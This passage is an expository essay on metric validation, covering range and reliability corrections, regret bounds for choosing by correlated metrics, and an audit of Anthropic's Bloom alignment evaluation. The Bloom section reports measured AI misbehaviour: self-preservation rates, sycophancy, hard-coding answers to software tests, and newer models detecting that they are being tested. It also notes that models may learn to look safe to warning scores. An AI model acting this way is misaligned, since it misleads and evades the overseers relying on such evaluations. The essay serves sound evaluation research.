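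Schönemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, distrusted such corrections altogether. They criticised a report on the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, in which corrections had raised some correlations from 0.24 to 0.38 and from 0.25 to 0.50. These were *multiple correlations* between grades and the best-fitting combination of several predictors. Such a combination always fits some noise, so the correlation needs a downward correction, known as shrinkage. This correction gave negative values of $R^2$ for two departments, and the report left it out because it did not seem compatible with the range correction. Schönemann and Heene interpreted this as a consistent preference for upward corrections over downward ones, and noted that testers rarely check the assumptions behind either.

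Their simulations support the complaint. With two useless predictors, the multiple correlation averaged 0.27 across groups of 25 students. Correcting that average with Case 2 and a spread ratio of 0.49 would raise it to 0.50, although the true correlation is zero. A machine-learning team runs the same risk if it fits a weighted combination of metrics to a few models and then corrects for a narrow range.

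Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the standard corrections had been much too large. Reviewers usually knew the spread of applicants' test scores for only a few studies, so they calculated the ratio of employees' spread to applicants' spread in those studies and applied it to the rest. One European review of mental ability tests got a ratio of 0.62, partly by inferring it from hiring rates. After allowing for noise in the performance ratings, the review used this ratio to raise the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.62. But 78 percent of its studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had hired on other grounds. If the hiring method has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, the ratio is usually at least 0.9.

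Sackett and colleagues therefore removed most of the range corrections. The last column of the table adds back a correction for the strongest indirect selection they considered plausible on average.

| Selection method | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate | With the largest plausible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
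| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Dropping the range correction explains only part of the declines. The earlier 0.51 for mental ability covered only jobs of medium complexity, and without the range correction it would have been 0.36. The further drop from 0.36 to 0.31 comes from including a wider set of jobs and studies. The lower figure for work samples comes from a newer review that had made no range correction.

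Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, challenged the advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. *Correction for range restriction* works through 20 research scenarios and describes many ways to misapply the formulas, but concludes that correcting still gives better estimates. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023), Sackett and colleagues stood by their revised figures.

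They argue convincingly that reviewers should not borrow a spread ratio from studies with a different kind of selection. Their argument that the remaining distortion is small is weaker, because a correlation can fall substantially while the test's spread hardly changes, as happened with the review panel. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on an interview that has a correlation of 0.5 with a mental test and 0.4 with performance. The test's spread among those hired is still 0.92 of its spread among all applicants, but a true correlation of 0.40 between test and performance falls to 0.31. The correction in the table's last column does not account for this direct link between the interview and performance.

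When no trustworthy correction is available, Sackett and colleagues prefer to leave the correlation uncorrected, on a "principle of conservative estimation" that a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate. This is sensible for employers, whose samples cover too narrow a range. But machine-learning samples often cover too wide a range, in which case leaving the correlation uncorrected overstates it.

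### Spearman's correction for noise

To undo the effect of random error on a correlation, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}}$$

This estimates the correlation between true scores. But anyone who uses the metric has only its noisy scores, so a claim about its usefulness should correct only for noise in the outcome and leave out rel$_x$.

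When a correlation needs both corrections and the sample was selected on the metric, Hunter and colleagues advise correcting first for noise in the outcome, using the outcome's reliability in the sample, and then for range. Any reliability used for the metric has to come from the target population. Among units that passed a cut-off on the metric, those with low true scores must have had errors that raised their measured scores, so true scores and errors are no longer independent and the metric's reliability in the sample is no longer meaningful.

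Spearman's formula is safe when the reliabilities are well known. With only 50 tasks per checkpoint, the misbehaviour rate has a reliability of about 0.18 and the observed correlation is 0.21, which the formula corrects back to 0.5. But if the laboratory has 30 checkpoints and estimates the reliability by comparing two sets of 25 tasks, the estimate will be 0.04 or lower about one time in three, and most of those low estimates will be negative. An estimate of 0.04 gives a corrected correlation of 1.05, which is impossible, and a negative estimate can't be used because the formula requires the square root of the reliability.

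Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found this in real data. They compared two scores for how hard a training example is. One measures a network's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Both scores change with the random seed of the training run. They averaged each score over two seeds, then correlated the two scores within each of the 100 classes of an image dataset, with about 500 images per class. Spearman's correction gave correlations above 1 in size in 70 of the 100 classes, the largest about 24,000.

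Li and Ni proved that the formula's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds. The squared error grows like one over the estimated reliability, and estimates just above zero are common enough to make its average infinite. Such estimates become extremely rare with many units and decent reliability, so the failure matters mainly in small, noisy studies. Cutting impossible values back to 1 doesn't help much. In a simulation with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 with no correction.

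They propose these checks:

- Test whether each reliability is clearly above zero, at the 10 percent level. If either fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say so.
- If both pass, divide by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which keeps the correction modest.
- Check whether the noise grows or shrinks with the score. If the relation is strong, compute a second bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two.
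- Take the two scores from different training runs if errors within a run are related. In their data these errors had a correlation of 0.28, and a simulation with a similar figure inflated the estimate by 0.15.

In the simulation with 50 units, the procedure made no correction 87 percent of the time and was about as accurate as never correcting. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. When the true correlation was 0.8, it was too conservative and another method did better. Valid intervals also show how little a small study can establish about the true correlation. At a reliability of 0.2, one such interval was about 1.9 wide, out of a possible 2.

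No such correction applies to variation that isn't noise. Li and Ni found that on a science quiz, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt but lost by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings would put Qwen ahead and hide the reversal. Researchers should report each setting separately when a result names a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does.

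### Slope, correction or new data

If the researchers chose units by their scores on the metric, and users want forecasts, the best figures to report are the regression slope and the scatter around the line, because they require no correction and no estimate of how widely scores vary in another population. They hold only over the range of scores that the sample covers.

A corrected correlation is useful for estimating how well a metric ranks units in a particular population. The researchers should know which variable was used to select the sample and have measured its spread in that population, which is easy if the variable is a metric that is quick to compute. The scatter plot should show a linear trend with even scatter across the range, and the interval around the corrected correlation should be narrow enough to affect a decision. The write-up should report the raw correlation beside the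 corrected one, along with the spread ratio, any reliabilities, and the sources of these values.

If those conditions don't hold, the laboratory needs new data. It can reduce noise by running more tasks. Running 500 per checkpoint instead of 50 would raise the reliability of the misbehaviour rate from 0.18 to 0.69 and the uncorrected correlation from 0.21 to about 0.42. If the problem is restricted range, the laboratory can measure a random sample of the target population. Schönemann and Heene proposed doing this for the GRE by admitting a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, and wondered why nobody had tried it in 70 years. The Army Air Forces had done much the same with its pilots. A laboratory can do it more easily because it can run its long tasks on a shelved checkpoint without releasing it.

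## What a correlation guarantees about a choice

Suppose the invented laboratory measures warning scores and misbehaviour on a random sample of its target population and again finds a correlation of 0.5. It then has ten new checkpoints and will release the one with the lowest warning score. The relevant measure for this decision is the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen checkpoint behaves than the best of the ten. If the chosen one misbehaves on 9 percent of tasks and the best on 7 percent, the regret is 2 percentage points.

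Personnel psychologists worked out long ago how much a test with a given correlation gains on average. A correlation of 0.5, for example, captures half of the possible gain. Viola, in a paper of November 2026, calculates the largest regret that a given correlation allows. For someone who chooses among ten candidates separately on each task, even a correlation of 0.85 does not rule out the largest possible loss.

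### The average gain

In the 1930s psychologists often judged a test by how much it reduced the error in forecasting each person's performance. A correlation of 0.5 reduces that error by only 13 percent, because $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$ is 0.87. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this standard made useful tests look almost worthless. An employer who hires only the best-scoring applicants doesn't need an accurate forecast of every applicant's performance. If half of the current staff are satisfactory and the test correlates 0.5 with performance, an employer who hires the top 30 percent of scorers can expect 74 percent of them to be satisfactory. Hiring only the top 10 percent raises that share to 84 percent.

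The benefit also depends on how common the desired outcome is. If only 5 percent of people are satisfactory, Taylor and Russell's tables give 19 percent among the top tenth of scorers, so most of those hired would still be unsatisfactory. Avoiding a rare bad outcome is easier. If 10 percent of the laboratory's checkpoints behave unacceptably, the same calculation gives about 0.7 percent among the tenth with the lowest warning scores. (Both figures assume bell curves and a straight-line relation that holds out to the extremes.)

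Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, restated a result he had published in 1946, which gives the correlation a direct meaning for selection. When the relation is a straight line, the people selected are on average $r$ times as far above the mean on the outcome as they are on the test, in standard deviations. With $A$ for the average standardised score of those selected and $\sigma_y$ for the spread of the outcome, the gain over choosing at random is

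$$G = r\,\sigma_y\,A$$

If scores and outcomes have distributions of the same shape, $r$ is the share of the possible gain that a test achieves, since a perfect test has $r = 1$. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing among ten with a metric whose correlation is 0.5 therefore gains 0.77 standard deviations on average. For the laboratory, where one standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the chosen checkpoint would misbehave on about 8.5 percent of tasks on average, compared with 10 percent for a random choice and 6.9 percent for the best of the ten. The average regret is about 1.5 points. With a hundred checkpoints to choose from, the gain and the regret both rise to 1.25 standard deviations.

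For cases where the assumptions fail, Brogden recommended computing the share of the possible gain directly from the outcomes, without a correlation. In his example, 51 people have an average outcome of 4.00. The 12 whom the predictor selects average 4.91, and the best 12 average 6.02, so the predictor achieves 0.91/2.02, or 45 percent, of the gain from perfect selection.

The formula for the gain is easy to misuse. John Hunter used it in 1983 to estimate that American employers could gain about $80 billion a year if the public employment service selected applicants with an aptitude test. He assumed a correlation of 0.5 and one hire for every ten applicants. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* gave $1.5 billion to $10 billion as a more plausible range. It rejected the corrections for range and noise that had produced the 0.5, and pointed out that the formula measures the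 gain over hiring at random, although employers already had some way of choosing. The second point also applies to the laboratory. If it already chooses by a method with a correlation of 0.4, and adding the warning score raises the combined correlation to 0.5, the score improves the average choice by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Two metrics with the same correlation

Viola studies tables of $K$ candidates on $T$ tasks. Each candidate has a real success rate on each task and a score from a metric that is easier to measure, such as its success rate in a robot simulator. The correlation pools all $K \times T$ candidate-task pairs.

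Someone can use the scores to choose the highest-scoring candidate on each task. The regret is then the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one, averaged over tasks. They can also choose the model with the highest average score and use it for all tasks. The regret is then the gap between the best average success rate and the chosen model's.

In Viola's illustration, three candidates called A, B and C attempt three tasks, and three metrics score them:

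| Metric | Correlation with real results | Tasks where the best candidate scores highest | Regret when choosing per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 2 of 3 | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0 of 3 | 20 points |
| 3 | 0.171 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Metric 1 ranks B and C in the wrong order on the second task, where their real success rates differ by 20 points. Averaged over three tasks, this is a loss of 6.7 points. Choosing by metric 2 loses 20 points on every task, so the average loss is also 20 points. Ignoring metric 2 and using C for every task would have lost only 16.7 points.

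The two metrics can have the same correlation because $r$ depends on the total squared error in the scores, regardless of which scores contain it. Much of metric 1's error must make scores too high or too low without changing which candidate comes first. Metric 3 is an extreme case because its scores are badly wrong about which tasks are hard, which ruins the correlation, but they rank the candidates correctly on every task.

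### Why more candidates need a higher correlation

Viola examines the largest possible regret for any metric with a given correlation. Suppose the best candidate on some task beats another by a gap $g$. The smallest total squared error that allows a wrong choice between them comes from giving both the score halfway between their real success rates. They then tie for first place, and the worst case assumes that the user picks the worse one. Each of the two scores is off by $g/2$, so the total squared error is $g^2/2$, however many other candidates there are.

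The correlation limits the squared error over the whole table to a share $1-r^2$ of the variation in real results. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4, and the error allowed is at most $KT(1-r^2)/4$. A metric that makes the mistake on all $T$ tasks must stay within that allowance:

$$T\,\frac{g^2}{2} \le \frac{KT(1-r^2)}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \le \sqrt{\frac{K(1-r^2)}{2}}$$

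Each extra candidate increases the total error that a given correlation allows, but a wrong choice still requires errors in only two scores. So a metric can be accurate for nearly all the candidates and have a high correlation, yet be wrong about the top two on every task. With five candidates and $r = 0.9$, this bound allows a regret of 69 points.

The simple bound stops excluding anything once $1-r^2$ reaches $2/K$. Viola's exact analysis is a little more generous, because a table with that much variation has several successful candidates on some tasks, and a metric would have to score all of them too low before a failure came first. The result is that a correlation guarantees something about choosing per task only if $1-r^2$ is below about $2.92/K$. At $r = 0.9$ the guarantee survives for fourteen candidates and is gone from fifteen on. (The exact limit is slightly below $2.92/K$, which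 is why fifteen is already too many.)

| Candidates | Guarantees nothing at or below | Guarantees a regret of at most 5 points from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | r = 0.51 | r = 0.9992 |
| 5 | r = 0.71 | r = 0.9995 |
| 10 | r = 0.85 | r = 0.9998 |
| 25 | r = 0.94 | r = 0.9999 |

Rank correlations give no stronger guarantee. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, has a reported Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. By the corresponding bound, this guarantees nothing about a choice made with the benchmark. BLEU's original correlation of 0.99 over five systems excludes the worst outcomes but still allows a loss of about a fifth of the human rating scale.

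### What published correlations rule out

Viola applied the bound to 798 validations in four areas. In 766 of them, the correlation was too low, given the number of candidates, to guarantee anything.

| Metrics under test | Choice | Validations | Correlations that guarantee nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation metrics, WMT 2022–2025 | 10 to 20 translation systems | 702 | 673 |
| Reward models, on data from PPE | 32 answers to a question | 70 | 70 |
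| Small language models | 25 sets of training data for a larger model | 13 | 10 |
| Quick scores for untrained networks | 15,625 network designs | 13 | 13 |

Robotics papers compare at most eight candidates, so their correlations have an easier standard to meet. Even so, none of the 51 correlations in eleven papers guarantees a regret under five points. The highest, 0.995, allows a regret of 14.4 points.

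These statements cover only what a reader can conclude from $r$ and $K$ alone. The actual losses were often smaller, but some were large. On 587 of the 702 WMT validations, using a metric to choose a translation system for each kind of text gave worse results than using the single best system throughout, and it gave better results on only 86. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the best system in advance, but it shows that a team with a good all-round candidate can lose by choosing per task. In one robotics comparison, choosing robot controllers by simulator lost 41.5 points per task, while using the best single controller throughout lost 25.5.

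### Correlations that come from task difficulty

When results are pooled over tasks, a metric can have a high correlation just from matching each task's average, like the rule that gave every token its text's average activation. Suppose every candidate's score on a task were the task's average success rate. The scores would be useless for comparing candidates, but their correlation with the real results would be the square root of the share of variance that lies between tasks. Viola proves that an $r$ no higher than this is compatible with picking the worst candidate on every task.

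This happened with AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judging whether web-browsing agents have completed their tasks. In its table of four agents on four sets of tasks, 87 percent of the variance in success lay between the sets, so a metric that tracked only the difficulty of each set would have a correlation of 0.932 with success. A rule-based checker had a correlation of 0.931 with the experts' verdicts, but a correlation that high doesn't rule out any choice of agent, even the worst. The checker was still somewhat informative, since choosing agents with it lost 7.1 points per set, compared with 18.9 for the worst possible choices.

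Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect for a language model judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved 21 percent of the gain that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Brogden's rule predicts 27 percent from the within-prompt correlation, much closer to the result than the 47 percent it would predict from the overall correlation. Ties may explain part of the remaining gap, as the judge gave equal scores in 67 percent of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21 to 61 percent.

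### The mean maximum rank violation

Some robotics papers also report a statistic that measures ranking mistakes by their real cost. The developers of SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot controllers, introduced the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) in 2024. For each candidate on each task, one finds the other candidates that the metric places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among them. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all candidates and tasks. With $p_{it}$ for the real success rate of candidate $i$ on task $t$,

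$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\;\max_{j\text{ misordered with }i}|p_{it}-p_{jt}|$$

and a candidate with no misordered rivals counts as zero. In the three-candidate illustration, metric 1 reverses one pair with a gap of 0.2. Both members of the pair get 0.2 and the other seven entries are zero, so the MMRV is 0.4/9 = 0.044. Metric 2 makes such a mistake on all three tasks and has an MMRV of 0.133.

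The guarantee follows almost at once. Whenever the wrong candidate comes first, its own entry and the entry of the best candidate are both at least as large as the loss. The $K$ entries for that task therefore add up to at least twice the loss, and averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{regret when choosing per task} \le \frac{K}{2}\times\text{MMRV}$$

(If two candidates can tie for first place, the bound is $K$ times the MMRV.) For metrics 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.067 and 0.200, which are exactly the losses from choosing with them. This bound also tightens faster than the correlation's bound as a metric improves, because small ranking mistakes lower the correlation very little but count in full in the MMRV.

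The MMRV guaranteed a regret of at most five points for only 7 of the 48 robotics validations that reported it, so it does not make up for weak evidence. Viola also used Kendall's tau to test how well the MMRV and the correlation ranked metrics by the regret they actually produced. The MMRV did better for translation, with a median tau of 0.52 against 0.32 for the correlation, but worse for network designs, at −0.04 against 0.35.

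Even a perfect MMRV of zero guarantees little when choosing one model for all tasks. For example, one model might succeed 60 percent of the time on task 1 and never on task 2, while a second never succeeds on task 1 and succeeds 50 percent of the time on task 2. A simulator scores the first model at 10 percent on task 1, the second at 90 percent on task 2, and both at zero elsewhere. It ranks the models correctly on each task, but the second model averages 45 percent in the simulator against the first model's 5, and only 25 percent in reality against the first model's 30. In the three-candidate illustration, metric 3 also has a perfect MMRV, but B, the worst candidate overall, has the highest average score, and choosing it loses 20 points.

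Any statistic that uses only the order within each task has this weakness. In WorldGym, a simulator tested with three robot controllers on 17 tasks, choosing one controller for all the tasks could still lose 52 points even if the MMRV were perfect. The pooled correlation of 0.785, combined with the published table of real results, rules out any loss because it reflects the size of the differences across tasks. Someone choosing a single controller therefore needs each candidate's average score and average real result as well as the MMRV.

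### How pessimistic the worst case is

The worst case covers every set of scores that would produce the published correlation, including many that no real metric would give. A metric with random errors leads to much less regret. Viola added random errors to nine published tables of real results. Each halving of the errors divided the actual regret by about 3.2 but the correlation's bound by only 1.75. With errors of one percentage point, the bound was 180 times the average regret. The actual regret is so much smaller because small random errors reverse the order of two candidates only when they are nearly equal, and then the wrong choice adds little regret.

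The same holds for real metrics on the network designs. Even with the full table of results, the correlation allowed a regret of 67 points for each of the 13 quick scores, but the actual regret was 2.0 points for the best score and 5.4 for the median one. So the lack of a guarantee from the correlation is not evidence that a metric chooses badly. The average-case formula can estimate how well it chooses, but only if we assume that errors are unrelated to which candidate is best. That assumption is doubtful for a warning score if some models have learned to look safe, because the errors would then be largest for the models that most need to be caught.

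In other respects the guarantees are too optimistic, because they treat the published results as exact. Robot experiments often rest on 10 to 75 trials per task. With so few trials, the success rates are too uncertain to guarantee a choice within five points, even with a perfect simulator. The guarantees also cover only the candidates and tasks in the table. By Viola's method, extending a five-point guarantee to new tasks with 95 percent confidence takes 120 randomly drawn tasks, even if the metric chose perfectly on all of them. The robotics tables had at most 17 tasks.

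### Testing a shortlist

In *top-k screening*, a team uses the metric to pick the $k$ most promising candidates, evaluates those properly and keeps the best, so it depends less on the metric. Suppose the laboratory runs its long tasks on the three checkpoints with the lowest warning scores and releases the best of them, instead of releasing the lowest-scoring one directly. If the correlation is 0.5 and the long evaluations are accurate, the average gain rises from 0.77 to about 1.3 standard deviations, or 85 percent of what a perfect metric would achieve. The released checkpoint would misbehave on about 7.4 percent of tasks instead of 8.5 percent, and the laboratory would run three long evaluations instead of the ten needed to test every checkpoint.

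The worst case also improves, but less reliably. In two of eleven validations with complete tables, the pooled correlation guaranteed that choosing one candidate outright would lose at most five points. It guaranteed the same for testing the top two in six of the eleven. Viola also calculated how many real trials screening would save compared with testing every candidate to the same standard. If the published success rates were exact, screening would save between 21 and 100 percent of the trials in seven of eight robotics validations and none in the eighth.

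### Reporting the realised regret

Anyone who has both the metric's scores and the real outcomes can measure the regret from choosing by the metric. Suppose the laboratory has followed up 200 checkpoints and usually chooses among ten. It can draw ten of the 200 at random, pick the one with the lowest warning score, record its regret (how much worse it behaves than the best of the ten), and repeat this a thousand times. The average regret should be about 1.5 percentage points if the straight-line model holds. The laboratory should also report the regret of a random choice, which would be about 3.1 points, and that of its current method.

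The thousand draws reuse the same 200 checkpoints, so a confidence interval has to come from resampling the checkpoints rather than the draws. Noise in the outcomes also inflates the measured regret, because the checkpoint that appears best of the ten is partly lucky. With only 50 tasks per checkpoint, this noise would be much larger than the real differences between checkpoints.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) tests a version that needs fewer measurements, for cases where nobody has measured all the candidates. In each round, the auditor draws a pool, takes the candidate that the metric ranks first, and measures it against one newly drawn candidate. The result is how often the new candidate wins by more than a set margin. Over 432 predictive models for choosing network designs and training settings, this frequency had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with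 how the models performed in an actual search. For $R^2$, the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation with regret fell as low as 0.33. The audit is conservative, because the new candidate will sometimes beat even the best candidate in the pool.

A realised regret applies only to the decision and the set of options it was measured on. Using SIMPLER to choose a robot controller lost 1.7 points per task when there were six to choose from, but 14.2 points when Viola restricted each task to the pair for which SIMPLER worked worst. A laboratory that normally compares two or three strong checkpoints should therefore test the metric on small pools of strong checkpoints, instead of on ten drawn at random.

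The metric's settings have to match as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained small language models to find out which of two data sets was better to train on. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, reversed the answer. A regret measured at one learning rate would have been a poor guide to choices made at the other.

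## Auditing and reporting an alignment evaluation

Developers now rely on automated alignment evaluations when assessing new models. Anthropic has used Petri, its automated auditing tool, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In December 2025 Anthropic released a companion tool, Bloom, which measures how often a model shows a specified behaviour. Bloom's developers published two validation studies in enough detail for an outsider to audit them.

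### How Bloom scores a model

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes an alignment evaluation with four stages. First, a language model reads a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and decides what counts as an example. It then invents scenarios that might elicit the behaviour. Next, it plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. Finally, a judge model reads each transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main metric, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

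The evaluation needs evidence that the judge's scores match a careful human reading and that elicitation rates show which models are more prone to the behaviour. The unit of analysis is the transcript for the first claim and the model for the second. Gupta and colleagues tested the first claim with hand-labelled transcripts and the second with models prompted to misbehave.

### The 40 hand-labelled transcripts

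The researchers labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models judge the same transcripts. Anthropic published each model's Spearman correlation with the human scores. The table gives six of these correlations, with 95 percent intervals that treat the transcripts as independent.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
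| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

The spread of the sample probably raised these figures. Gupta and colleagues picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which is a sensible way to test a judge on all kinds of cases. But a well-behaved model produces mostly low scores. If its scores vary half as much as those in the sample, the range formula lowers 0.86 to about 0.64. The judge would then put about 73 percent of transcript pairs in the same order as the human does, compared with 83 percent in the sample.

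The 40 transcripts may also carry less information than 40 independent ones, because a judge that misunderstands a behaviour will misjudge every transcript of that behaviour. In the worst case, where all the transcripts for a behaviour carry only as much information as one independent transcript, the interval for Opus 4.1 would run from 0.47 to 0.97. Someone who wants to use Bloom for a single behaviour has only three or four relevant transcripts, which is too few for a useful correlation.

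Opus 4.1's correlation is a little inflated because it was the best of 11 judges. Luck cannot explain most of the correlation, since the best of 11 useless judges would typically reach only about 0.25 on 40 transcripts. The inflation would be larger if all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.75 and made unrelated errors, in which case the best would score about 0.85 on average. But the actual judges were far from equal, so only two or three had a realistic chance of coming first, and the inflation is probably a few hundredths.

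The top two judges scored the same transcripts and largely agreed (their correlation was 0.85), so the overlap between their intervals understates the evidence that they differ. A test that accounts for this correlation gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference, or slightly more for rank correlations. This is decent evidence that Opus was the better judge with these prompts, though the test doesn't correct for the other nine judges.

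Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts that Claude judges had scored badly, and they say this probably helped Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that it would be a poor judge with instructions written for it. They wrote their labels only after the instructions were final, so they didn't tune the instructions to the labels. But the instructions may have given the judge the researchers' own reading of borderline cases, which other people might not share.

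Gupta and colleagues had each judge model score the same 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. Repeated scoring is useful evidence of reliability, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

### Agreement at high and low scores

Opus and the human labels agreed best when Opus gave a low score (1 to 3) or a high one (7 to 10). Gupta and colleagues say they care most about these extremes, because they usually use a threshold to turn scores into a yes or no. They also examined the few cases where one rating was low and the other high, and found no systematic error.

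Agreement on clear cases shows that the judge recognises flagrant misbehaviour and obviously good conduct, which is necessary but easier than judging borderline transcripts. With a threshold of 7, borderline transcripts are those that score around 6 or 7. Any competent judge will give much the same elicitation rate to a model whose transcripts mostly score 1 or 10. But if many of its transcripts score between 5 and 8, the rate depends on judgements that the clear cases do not test. Scenarios with middling average scores also varied most from run to run when the researchers ran each scenario five times.

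A threshold also requires separate error rates for false alarms and missed cases, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean transcripts would flag almost 7 percent of all transcripts. Forty transcripts are too few to rule out a 5 percent false-alarm rate, because even a judge that made no mistakes on 25 clean transcripts could have a true rate as high as 11 percent.

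Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, give more evidence about scores in the middle of the scale. They built 904 test scenarios, some of them with Bloom's first two stages, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge with their own instructions. To check the judge, they chose 50 scenarios by its score on a five-point scale: 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline cases. Five people rated each scenario. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the average human scores. But when they sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the humans agreed only 70 percent of the time.

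The human raters disagreed with one another about three times as much on borderline cases as on failures, so some of that 30 percent reflects real ambiguity. More worrying, the judge and the majority of raters seldom picked the same reasons for calling something a failure. Their overlap was 0.11 for signs of bad behaviour and 0.69 for signs of good behaviour, where 1 is perfect overlap. A judge that reaches the right verdict for different reasons may misjudge new kinds of transcript.

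### Models prompted to misbehave

An evaluation of real models lacks a known right answer, because nobody knows how often each one misbehaves. Alignment researchers therefore test their tools on *model organisms*, models that they have deliberately given a bad trait. Gupta and colleagues made ten by writing a system prompt (standing instructions to a model) for each of ten quirks, and compared each with the same model without the prompt. They generated 50 transcripts for each version, repeated this three times, and hid the prompt from the judge. The elicitation rates were clearly different for nine of the ten quirks, including these three:

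| Quirk | Ordinary model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | about 0% | about 70% |
| Deferring to users | about 0% | about 44% |
| Hard-coding answers to software tests | about 39% | about 87% |

The exception was self-promotion. When Bloom had example transcripts, it measured a rate of about 65 percent for the ordinary model and about 57 percent for the prompted one. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model really does promote itself that much. This is plausible, and if they are right, Bloom was correct in all ten cases. But they looked for the explanation after seeing the failure, and a fair count would review some of the successes the same way. Ten quirks is also a small sample, and nine successes out of ten is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 percent on other quirks of this kind.

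Like other extreme-group designs, this one shows that the elicitation rate responds to the behaviour, but not how well the rate ranks models that differ by a few points. The comparison was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers gave each prompted model the same description of the behaviour that they gave Bloom. A production model is not given that description, and its misbehaviour may take a form that nobody described. It may also misbehave less if it detects the test, and Gupta and colleagues found high rates of such awareness in newer Claude models.

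### What a ranking of 16 production models needs

Alongside the tool, Gupta and colleagues published elicitation rates for 16 production models on four behaviours, with 300 transcripts per model and behaviour. Some differences were large. For example, the rate of delusional sycophancy was 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on self-preservation, the rates were 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 300 independent transcripts per model, chance alone could produce gaps that small. Near a rate of 50 percent, a gap has to be at least about 8 percentage points to be significant.

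The published error bars show the standard deviation over three repetitions. With so few, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value shown. The error bars also leave out errors that come from the settings, because every repetition ran the suite with the same ones.

Gupta and colleagues measured some of those errors by ranking four Claude models for self-preferential bias under different settings. Agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. These values correspond to average Spearman correlations between pairs of rankings of about 0.58 and 0.17. The researchers call the rankings mostly robust to the first change and more sensitive to the second. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased almost every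 time, so its first place is much more reliable than the order of the other three.

Changing the model that conducts the conversations can have a large effect. For one quirk, the average scores of the ordinary and prompted models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, and by about 6 points when the other models did. If a conversational style draws more misbehaviour out of some developers' models than others', it changes the ranking. The judge could also favour models from its own family. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and a Claude model was the judge. However, Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism in their setup, and Opus 4.1 scored itself poorly on self-preservation, so there is no particular sign of favouritism in Bloom.

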